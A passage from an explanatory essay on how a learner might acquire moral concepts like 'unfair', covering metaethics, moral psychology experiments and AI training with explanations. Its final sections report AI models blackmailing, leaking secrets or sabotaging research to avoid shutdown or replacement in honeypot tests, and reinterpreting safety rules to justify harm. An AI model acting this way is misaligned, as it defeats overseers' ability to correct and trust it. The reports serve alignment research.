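Sinclair agrees that the role of moral concepts includes a link to motivation, but he thinks this supports *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgments are states similar to desires or preferences rather than beliefs about a moral part of reality. On this view, to judge that lying is wrong is roughly to disapprove of it. Non-cognitivists can easily explain the case of Utilitas and Kantopia, because the two communities have opposite attitudes to killing one person to save many. Horgan and Timmons also used Moral Twin Earth to defend non-cognitivism.

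Sinclair presents Wedgwood with a dilemma. If the rule linking judgments to intentions is all that determines what "better" refers to, there is no reason to think that the concept stands for a worldly property, because someone can follow the rule perfectly without her judgments responding to anything in the world. If something else helps determine the reference, it could be a causal connection to a property, but then the problem of Moral Twin Earth returns. It could instead be something that people needn't grasp to have the concept, but then two concepts could have the same rule while only one of them referred to a real property. Sinclair finds that implausible, since people would master both concepts in exactly the same way.

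Williams has a partial answer, because for him the extra factor is the moral truth. If the moral truth is the same for everyone, it can't make two concepts with the same role differ in reference. But his answer assumes there is a property of wrongness for the concepts to refer to, which Sinclair and Mackie would both dispute, for different reasons. It also doesn't explain why a concept should refer to a property that its users' judgments don't respond to.

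Non-cognitivists have a difficulty of their own with inferences. Consider this argument:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to steal is wrong.

Someone can accept the second line without disapproving of stealing, so "wrong" can't simply be expressing disapproval there. If it expresses disapproval in the first line and means something else in the second, the argument shouldn't be valid, but it obviously is. Non-cognitivists have proposed several solutions, and Schroeter and Schroeter consider it an open question whether any of them works.

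If non-cognitivism is true, a learner has no property to find behind people's use of "wrong". We can still say that "wrong" applies to wrong acts, but we would then be taking a moral position ourselves. The learner instead learns people's attitudes, including what they disapprove of, under what conditions, and what would change their minds. This is still more than a list of verdicts, because people may disapprove of something just because they have the facts wrong, or may have conflicting attitudes. A learner could discover that people would stop calling a shift rota unfair once they knew how managers had drawn it up, but it could not discover that everyone's settled and well-informed attitudes were mistaken, because there would be nothing for them to be mistaken about.

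### Could the same role lead to a different property?

Matti Eklund, in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), considers what would follow if a word's role in choice and blame didn't determine its reference. Another community could then use the word "right" to settle what to do, exactly as we do, but refer to a different property with it. We might say "Breaking this promise is not right" and keep the promise, while they say "Breaking this promise is right" and break it. Both statements would be true, because the two words refer to different properties.

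This is a problem for anyone who believes that reality itself favours some ways of living over others, a view that Eklund calls *ardent realism*. An ardent realist wants to ask which community is living in the way reality favours. Asking whether breaking the promise is *right* doesn't express this question, because the answer is no in her language and yes in theirs. Any other word she tried, such as "better" or "ought", could have a counterpart in the other community that raises the same problem, so she seems to have no words for her question.

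Ardent realists can avoid this problem by accepting what Eklund calls *referential normativity*, the view that having the same normative role is enough to give two words the same reference. The imagined community is then impossible as described, and the two communities can ask each other directly which acts are right. Eklund thinks ardent realists have no other reasonable choice, but he takes no position on whether the view is true. Wedgwood and Williams offer ways to defend it, though Williams allows for people like Suzy. Schroeter and Schroeter reject it because of cases like Doug's, and leave open how damaging this is for ardent realists.

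If referential normativity is false, a learner could discover exactly what a community's word "right" refers to without settling whether it should act on that property or on the one another community's word refers to. Its developers could tell it to follow the people it works for. But at the company with two offices, they would have to specify which office it should follow when a decision affects both, and neither office's meaning of "unfair" would determine which.

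## Whether the reasons people give are the ones they use

So far we have assumed that a learner can find out which inferences people draw. The obvious method, asking people for their reasons, can fail because they may reach a judgment in one way and defend it in another.

Suppose Kim says it is unfair that a colleague's AI agent claims every good shift. A learner could record three different things about her reasoning:

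- Her *operative* inference is the one that produced the judgment. Perhaps it was "I lost my free Friday, so that was unfair."
- Her *stated* reason is the one she gives when somebody asks. She says that her colleague broke the rules.
- Her *endorsed* inference is the one she accepts after thinking it over. She checks the rules, finds nothing about agents in them, and settles on "The rest of us had no way of getting an agent like hers, so that was unfair."

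Which of these the learner needs depends on what determines the reference of "unfair":

| What determines reference | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| The property that causes people's judgments (Boyd) | Operative inferences |
| The inferences people are disposed to draw | Operative inferences |
| The role of the judgment in choice (Wedgwood) | Operative steps from judgment to intention |
| The commitments people hold one another to (Brandom) | Stated and endorsed reasons |
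| The morality people would reach after enough reflection (Jackson and Pettit) | Endorsed inferences |

On Brandom's view, a reason Kim made up on the spot still counts, because giving it commits her to objecting when other people break the rules. On the other views, stated reasons are useful only as evidence of what moved her or what she would accept on reflection.

### Principles people follow but can't state

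*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared the principles people follow with the ones they state. On a website, 332 volunteers read short stories about harm and rated what each character did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, and the two stories in a pair differed in only one respect. In one set, a man falls from a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, and five people further along the track survive. Evan pulls a lever to drop the man so his body will slow the boxcar. Frank pushes him off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops the man there.

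On average, people judged harm to be worse when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act, when it was a means and not a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. The researchers then showed participants pairs that they had rated in line with one of these principles and asked them to explain the difference. They collected 526 usable answers, some of which fell under more than one heading:

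| Principle | Gave a reason that fitted their ratings | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference | Blamed a slip or added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting is worse than failing to act | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Harm as a means is worse than as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

Some people may have had no explanation because they rated the two stories differently by accident. In most of the pairs that contrasted means with side effects, the average ratings differed by only about 0.3 points. When Cushman and colleagues repeated their analysis adjusting for the size of the average difference, the three principles still differed in how often people could explain their ratings.

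A learner that read only people's explanations would mostly have missed the principle about means and side effects. The researchers found it by comparing verdicts on stories that differ in a single premise, so well-chosen verdicts can reveal an inference that people use but can't put into words.

People followed the principle about contact and then disowned it, which raises a different problem. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now". If a learner is meant to capture the inferences people are disposed to draw, it should include the step from "He used his hands" to "That was worse", but it should leave that step out if it is meant to capture the inferences they endorse.

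Some of these patterns may not belong to the concept of wrongness. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect nonmoral judgments, and that these effects seem to explain the distinctions' influence on moral judgments. If so, a learner might do better to attribute the patterns to people's concepts of causing and intending.

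### Do people have reasons at all?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a university report on interviews with 31 American students. The students discussed a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on holiday. The two use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer answered each objection by pointing out that nobody was harmed. At the start 20% of the students thought the siblings' behaviour was okay, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others admitted they couldn't say why it was wrong. The researchers used the term *moral dumbfounding* for holding on to a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it.

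Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interviewer had talked the students out of mentioning reasons they did have. They ran a similar interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Of those 21, 19 heard the argument that nobody was harmed, and none changed their mind. The average number of listed reasons students gave fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 students said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet when asked, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had given answers that conflicted in this way, and all of them agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said that they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

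In another sample of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of those 14 had condemned the siblings, which conflicts with these beliefs. After interviews about the conflict, Royzman and colleagues counted only one student as truly dumbfounded.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the judgment. They imagine someone who refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort. A friend mentions that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and he answers, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the reason, but it isn't why he refused. In their first sample, 22 people saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act, but 12 of them had endorsed one of Royzman's reasons for condemning it.

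In McHugh and colleagues' samples of 110, 111 and 502 people, between 17% and 19% chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers then excluded everyone who had both stated and endorsed a relevant reason. To count as having a reason based on harm, people also had to apply it consistently, which meant condemning boxing and contact sports. In the largest sample, 69 of the remaining 345 people were dumbfounded. But the boxing test is too strict, because it rules out any reason that allows exceptions. People can accept "It might hurt them, so it was wrong" as a rule of thumb and still make an exception for boxers, who train for the risk and agree to it.

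A risk of harm can also be a reason when no harm follows, as with a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, asked 238 people about a milder version of the story, with first cousins instead of siblings. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it (a correlation of 0.64). This could be only because people expect harm from whatever they already condemn. In a second experiment, disgust also predicted condemnation better than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61). However, drawing people's attention to harms that could have happened made their judgments harsher, which suggests that the risk was part of their reason.

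So most people probably have some reason for condemning the siblings, but a minority may have none they can find. Some evidence also suggests that judging and finding reasons are separate processes. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that a demanding mental task made dumbfounding more common but didn't change people's judgments.

For a learner, the withdrawn reasons in Royzman's interviews matter more than the exact rate of dumbfounding. The students dropped their reasons after hearing a new premise, even though they didn't believe it. So a learner can't conclude that a premise defeats an inference just because someone drops the inference after hearing the premise. If it adds "Nobody was harmed" to a story, it should also check whether people believe that.

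### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed that people can easily produce reasons for positions they never took. They asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with twelve moral statements on a paper survey. One statement was that governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. While people filled in the second page, a strip of paper on the back of the clipboard secretly replaced two statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be allowed now seemed to have agreed that it should be forbidden.

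The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one of the two reversed answers, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. This is an example of *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that a choice they are defending isn't the one they made. Those arguments can't describe how people reached their original answers, but they might still use inferences that people accept, since someone can support surveillance on balance and still see a good case against it.

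Asking for explanations can change the views a researcher is trying to measure. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. A week later, the participants' views had moved towards the reversed answers, and had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. So a learner that asks Kim to defend her verdict on the shifts may make her more attached to whatever defence she gives.

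### Judging arguments instead of producing them

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people's own reasons are often poor because reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate the arguments others make to them. A speaker can start with a weak argument because listeners will object if they need a better one, but a listener has to be more careful because a bad argument might mislead them. On this theory, people should be better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own.

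Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this with a trick much like the clipboard one. People solved logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't just rejecting arguments they thought were someone else's.

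If the same is true of moral arguments, a learner should show people arguments to accept or reject rather than ask them to write explanations. It could also collect explanations from some people and have others judge them, without assuming that any explanation describes how its writer thinks.

The main difficulty is *belief bias*, the tendency to accept a bad argument because one already believes its conclusion. Consider this one:

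1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises leave open that the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found that people accepted arguments of this sort at the following rates:

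| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

When the conclusion is believable, people accept valid arguments only about 1.25 times as often as invalid ones (89 ÷ 71), so their acceptance is very weak evidence that the argument is good. When the conclusion is unbelievable, the ratio is 5.6 (56 ÷ 10). If moral arguments work similarly, a learner should pay most attention when people accept an argument for something they don't believe. If Owen, who condemns euthanasia, and Marta both said an argument for it was good, the learner would learn more from Owen's answer.

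Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that believing an argument's conclusion mostly makes people readier to say "valid", without making them worse at telling good arguments from bad. If so, a learner could estimate how ready each person is to agree and correct for it. But logic provides an independent test of which syllogisms are valid, and there is no such test for "She killed him, so it was wrong." A learner could still measure some of the bias by asking people about arguments of the same form whose conclusions they have no opinion about.

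People also tend to stick with a moral choice when given reasons against it. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas, consider reasons, and choose again. People switched slightly more often after reading reasons against their first choice than after reading reasons for it, but most kept that choice in both cases. They also gave higher ratings to reasons that supported it.

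Reasons may still have played a part in the first choice. Dilemmas have reasons on both sides, and someone who has already thought about the opposing ones learns little from reading them. Defeaters such as "Everyone had agreed to it" are different because they add a fact to the story. To observe people withdrawing judgments, a learner should therefore rely more on new facts than on familiar considerations.

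### Revising verdicts and principles together

Learning from endorsed inferences requires some account of what it is to think a judgment over. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of inference by changing any rule that leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and giving up any inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the state in which judgments and principles fit together *reflective equilibrium*.

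Kim might begin with the principle that it is unfair to benefit from an advantage that others can't have, which fits her verdict on the AI agent. Then someone mentions a colleague who gets the emergency shifts because he lives next door and can arrive in five minutes. Nobody else can have that advantage, but Kim thinks the arrangement is fair. She can change her mind about the colleague or change her principle. She decides that an advantage is unfair only if others can't have it and it has nothing to do with doing the job well. The new principle still fits her verdict on the agent, and she goes on to test it against other cases.

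This procedure allows both verdicts and principles to be corrected, so it suits a learner that expects mistakes in both. The participant who disowned the principle about physical contact had gone through one round of it. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival theories of justice, since someone who only makes their own opinions consistent may end up with consistent prejudices. Even then, two people can reach different equilibria, as Marta and Owen did when they resolved the same contradiction in opposite ways. Another problem is that people may come to hold a principle partly because an interviewer had them argue for it, as Strandberg's results suggest.

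Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect considered reasons on a larger scale. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant discussed how ChatGPT should answer one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what they pay attention to when making similar choices of their own, and summarised their answers on a "values card". One card on parenting was about instilling discipline and another about sparking curiosity.

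Participants then read stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In one story, a parent who wants their child to achieve things realises that curiosity can be a stronger motive than discipline alone. If most participants thought the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

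People reading the stories judge a reason that somebody else has produced, which Mercier and Sperber would expect them to do fairly well. There is a little evidence that this helped, though it comes from only one value. "Informed Autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people answered, whereas it slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

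In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues take the second figure to mean that people endorsed the values ranked above their own. That doesn't follow, because someone can think their value was ranked fairly and still disagree with the ranking.

The interviews could also distort what people meant. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder, and the chatbot produced a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow false religions. The chatbot replied that the card would only guide ChatGPT's conversations with the participant, although the study was collecting values for a shared graph. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow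 Christians", a condition that doesn't appear on it.

GPT-4 also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which people's judgments of what was wiser led back to where they started. That may mean Americans agree about wisdom more than expected, or that GPT-4 wrote its stories in a consistent direction. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having the model write equally convincing stories in reverse, such as one in which a parent gives up on curiosity and learns the value of discipline. If people approved of both changes, a learner couldn't use their answers to tell which value they endorse.

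## Teaching models with explanations

A manager's nephew sneaks an early look at the shift list, and the company labels this unfair. The label doesn't show a learner whether the problem was the broken rule, the family connection or the head start. If someone adds "because nobody else could see the list early", the learner knows the problem was the head start and can look for one in cases without a nephew or a rule.

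An explanation can also mention considerations that were outweighed. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. It is right to save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you feel you should apologise to your friend. Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* uses this case to distinguish *overall* judgments, which take everything relevant into account, from *contributory* reasons, which count for or against an act without settling the matter. The label "right" records only the overall judgment. A single reward also loses the separate reasons, because it adds the promise and the child's life together into one number.

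An explanation may give a reason without showing why it is a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik note that someone can explain why it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders by saying that people are dying. Asked why that is a reason, a utilitarian will mention consequences and a Kantian will mention dignity. The two could give a learner identical explanations of a thousand ordinary cases, and the learner would still not know what to do where their theories conflict.

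### From proofs to highlighted phrases

In the 1980s, researchers built programs that could learn a general rule from one example by explaining it to themselves. They called this *explanation-based learning*. In an example that Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli used in 1986, a program learns when it is safe to stack one thing on another:

1. The program starts with a theory of the subject. An object can safely go on top of a heavier one, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 units unless there is information to the contrary.
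2. It receives one example, a red box standing safely on a blue end table.
3. It proves from the theory that this stack is safe.
4. It keeps the facts that the proof used, drops the others, and puts variables in place of the particular box and table.

The resulting rule is that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can go on an end table. The rule doesn't mention colour because the proof never used it, whereas a learner that had only labels would need more examples to rule colour out. But the rule already followed from the theory, so the program had to be given nearly everything about stacking in advance, and nobody can give a learner a theory like that for "unfair".

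Later researchers got their explanations from people. A *rationale* is a reason that a person or model states for a verdict. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They deleted those phrases from copies of the reviews and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the originals. This made the classifier more accurate on new reviews.

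Rationales don't always help this much. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues collected written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained to produce both labels and explanations was no better at labelling new pairs than a model trained only on labels. One difference is that Zaidan and colleagues had built the connection between rationale and verdict into their method, while the later model had to learn how the explanations related to the labels.

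### Learning reasons from a judge

A more explicit way to connect reasons with verdicts is to have an agent store the reasons as rules. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed such an agent using the philosopher John Horty's *default logic*, in which a reason is a rule that leads from a fact to an obligation unless something overrides it. The agent delivers packages in a simple grid world and has to cross a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent will push someone in if it moves onto their square of the bridge. Two rules matter here:

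- $\delta_1 = B \to W$: if someone is on the bridge ($B$), wait ($W$).
- $\delta_2 = D \to R$: if someone is drowning ($D$), rescue them ($R$).

The agent's *reason theory* consists of its rules and an order of priority among them. At each step, the agent finds the rules that apply and checks whether any move fits all of them. If none does, it drops rules that conflict with higher-ranked ones. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, it picks one consistent set of rules at random. It then chooses a move that fits the remaining rules.

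Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no ranking. Someone is drowning, and someone else is standing on the bridge between the agent and the water. The agent learns from its mistake as follows:

1. To rescue the person it would have to move onto the bridge, which waiting forbids, so it can't follow both rules.
2. It happens to pick $\delta_1$ and stays where it is.
3. A judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. Formally, the feedback is the pair $(R, D)$.
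4. The agent checks whether it has the rule $D \to R$. It does, but it would have added the rule otherwise.
5. It ranks this rule above the one it followed, so that $\delta_1 < \delta_2$.

Next time the agent will attempt the rescue, but it will still wait for people on the bridge when nobody is drowning. It now treats "Someone is drowning" as a defeater for "Someone is on the bridge, so wait." If the judge had said only that it was wrong to stay put, the agent might have concluded that people on the bridge are never a reason to wait.

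The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the update, because it ranks the judge's reason above every rule it was following, whether or not that rule caused the mistake. Suppose it waits correctly for someone on the bridge, and the judge says it should have greeted a passer-by because the passer-by said hello. The agent will now rank greeting people above waiting, so it would push people into the river if it had to cross the bridge to return a greeting. The agent learns from the judge's reason what mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with everything else. Knoks and Slavkovik, criticising another system that ranks its values, add that the order of importance can change from one situation to the next.

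*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a first version of the agent, which learned to reason and act as intended in simulated bridge worlds. The judge was a program that applied rules written in advance, so the agent recovered a theory that somebody already had. The environment also told the agent whenever someone was on the bridge or in the water. An agent learning about unfairness from people would have to find out for itself which facts are relevant. The people would also disagree with one another, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

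### Which reason do the examples teach?

Language models can learn from explanations in ordinary prose. Some companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They commonly train a model on examples of the behaviour that such a document describes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between training on general text and training on these examples. In this stage, called *midtraining*, the model is trained on many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

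Their first experiment used two specs that explain the same cheese preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, each on documents about one spec. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant says things like "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". The copy that had seen the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese preferences fit both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

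There is a less interesting explanation, which is that a model that reads a lot of pro-American text becomes more pro-American, with or without the cheese. To separate the two, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

$$T(\text{documents and cheese}) - T(\text{cheese}) - T(\text{documents}) + T(\text{neither}),$$

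where $T$ measures how strongly a model shows the value after each kind of training. The result is positive only if the documents and the cheese preferences do more together than their separate effects add up to. With six models and two values there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five were too close to zero to count. For Llama the figure was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability, while another model, Mistral-Nemo, had almost the reverse pattern. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, the documents often seem to have changed the models' values directly, without changing what they learned from the cheese.

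Li and colleagues also tested something closer to a real danger. A model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and gets an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it is risky for a model to reason that the end justifies the means. It also borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples that followed were simple conversations, quite unlike the email tests. Two Qwen models took harmful actions at these rates:

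| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they found rates of 3% and 11% after the full training, so this result holds up better than the cheese experiment. With the documents, Li and colleagues also needed only about a fortieth as many examples to match the performance of examples alone on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, however, a large enough set of examples with written reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents.

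Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules to test whether the reasons in a spec help, or whether a longer spec simply covers more cases. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations did more to prevent what they call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

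It makes sense that explanations would help most here, because a person who knows what a rule is for can recognise a reading that defeats its purpose. But much of the overall improvement came from giving the models more detail, whether explanations or subrules. Subrules may be enough for the cases a developer can foresee, so a spec needs explanations mainly for the rest.

### Teaching Claude why

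In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. The researchers tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of *honeypot*, a staged temptation to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

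They first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resists very similar temptations. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it tended to discuss its ethics and values instead of ignoring the opportunity. The best instructions lowered the rate to about 3%.

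The most efficient training data put the dilemma in somebody else's hands. A user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks the model for advice. With only 3 million tokens (word fragments) of such conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of their largest set of honeypots:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
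| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more conversations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. It had never practised resisting the temptations in the honeypots, so it can't have done well just by recognising them. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

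Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. They left out one step at a time to find out which mattered. Claude had written the users' questions and then improved them, and leaving out the improvement made little difference (2%). Claude had also rewritten each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, almost as bad as with no training.

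The rewriting was therefore essential, but it may have improved the advice as well as the reasoning. In one published conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and says that the people responsible for the grid should decide. It also asks what caused an earlier blackout, proposes different levels of approval for different risks, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The model may have learned from this better advice as well as from the better reasoning.

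The honeypot comparison has a similar weakness. The best instructions told the assistant to be transparent, to argue openly against unjust rules and to leave the final decision to humans. Responses written under these instructions could differ in the assistant's actions as well as its reasons. One, for example, includes a plan to document an unfair evaluation and raise it through proper channels. A cleaner test would keep the actions and advice fixed and change only the reasons, by deleting them or replacing them with irrelevant ones. If a model learned just as much from "Don't sabotage your rival, because its name begins with N", the quality of the reasons would not matter.

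### Whose reasons, and does the model use them?

In all of these language-model experiments, models wrote the explanations, following a document or instructions from the developers. Nobody asked people which inferences they accept. The experiments are therefore evidence about what a model can learn from reasons, but they leave open whether it could discover what people mean by "unfair". In the cheese experiment, for example, the training could teach either value, but it could not reveal which value, if any, had led someone to prefer cream cheese. If a developer's explanation of fairness is wrong, this kind of training may spread the error to cases that the labels never covered.

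Documents about good behaviour might also work just by drawing a model's attention to the subject. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. The documents included reasons for the systems' choices. After further training in reasoning, the first copy did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two did about equally well, and both did as well as or better than a copy trained on neither set. When the models worked as agents, there was no significant difference on average.

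This can't be the whole explanation of the cheese experiment, where documents with different reasons led to different values. It is more plausible for the email tests, because Li and colleagues compared their documents with no documents, not with documents that gave bad reasons. However, the OpenAI researchers left out safety training, so their models never saw examples of good behaviour for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues needed both documents and examples to get their best results.

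A model can also recite a principle without acting on it. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work that year, and another on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. The documents had a large effect on what the copies did when the charter and the price later conflicted. The first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

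The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. A copy trained on the charter documents and these examples followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In a related experiment, they trained a model with reinforcement learning and had it reason in writing before it chose. It often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, then picked the cheapest anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

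The charter documents arguably explained very little. Their main reason for applying a rule was that the clerk's job is to apply the charter exactly, and better reasons might have been harder to override with contrary examples. The email tests offer some evidence for this, since the spec used in them did include explanations. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't read the documents. The explanations did protect the model, but a few contrary examples still made it about five times as likely to do harm.

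Explanations would be most valuable if they could teach a model to follow principles that nobody had demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses were covered in the documents but not demonstrated in the examples. Reading the documents raised the largest model's success on those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those clauses with general descriptions, so the models had learned partly from these additional examples.

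Kutasov and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that models act on what they learn from documents. Among their experimental models, those that remembered more of Anthropic's constitution blackmailed less, and the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

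OpenAI has also said it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version and hopes new training methods will help them internalise the principles. Reinforcement learning is another possible route to broad improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that this kind of training on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models' behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training.

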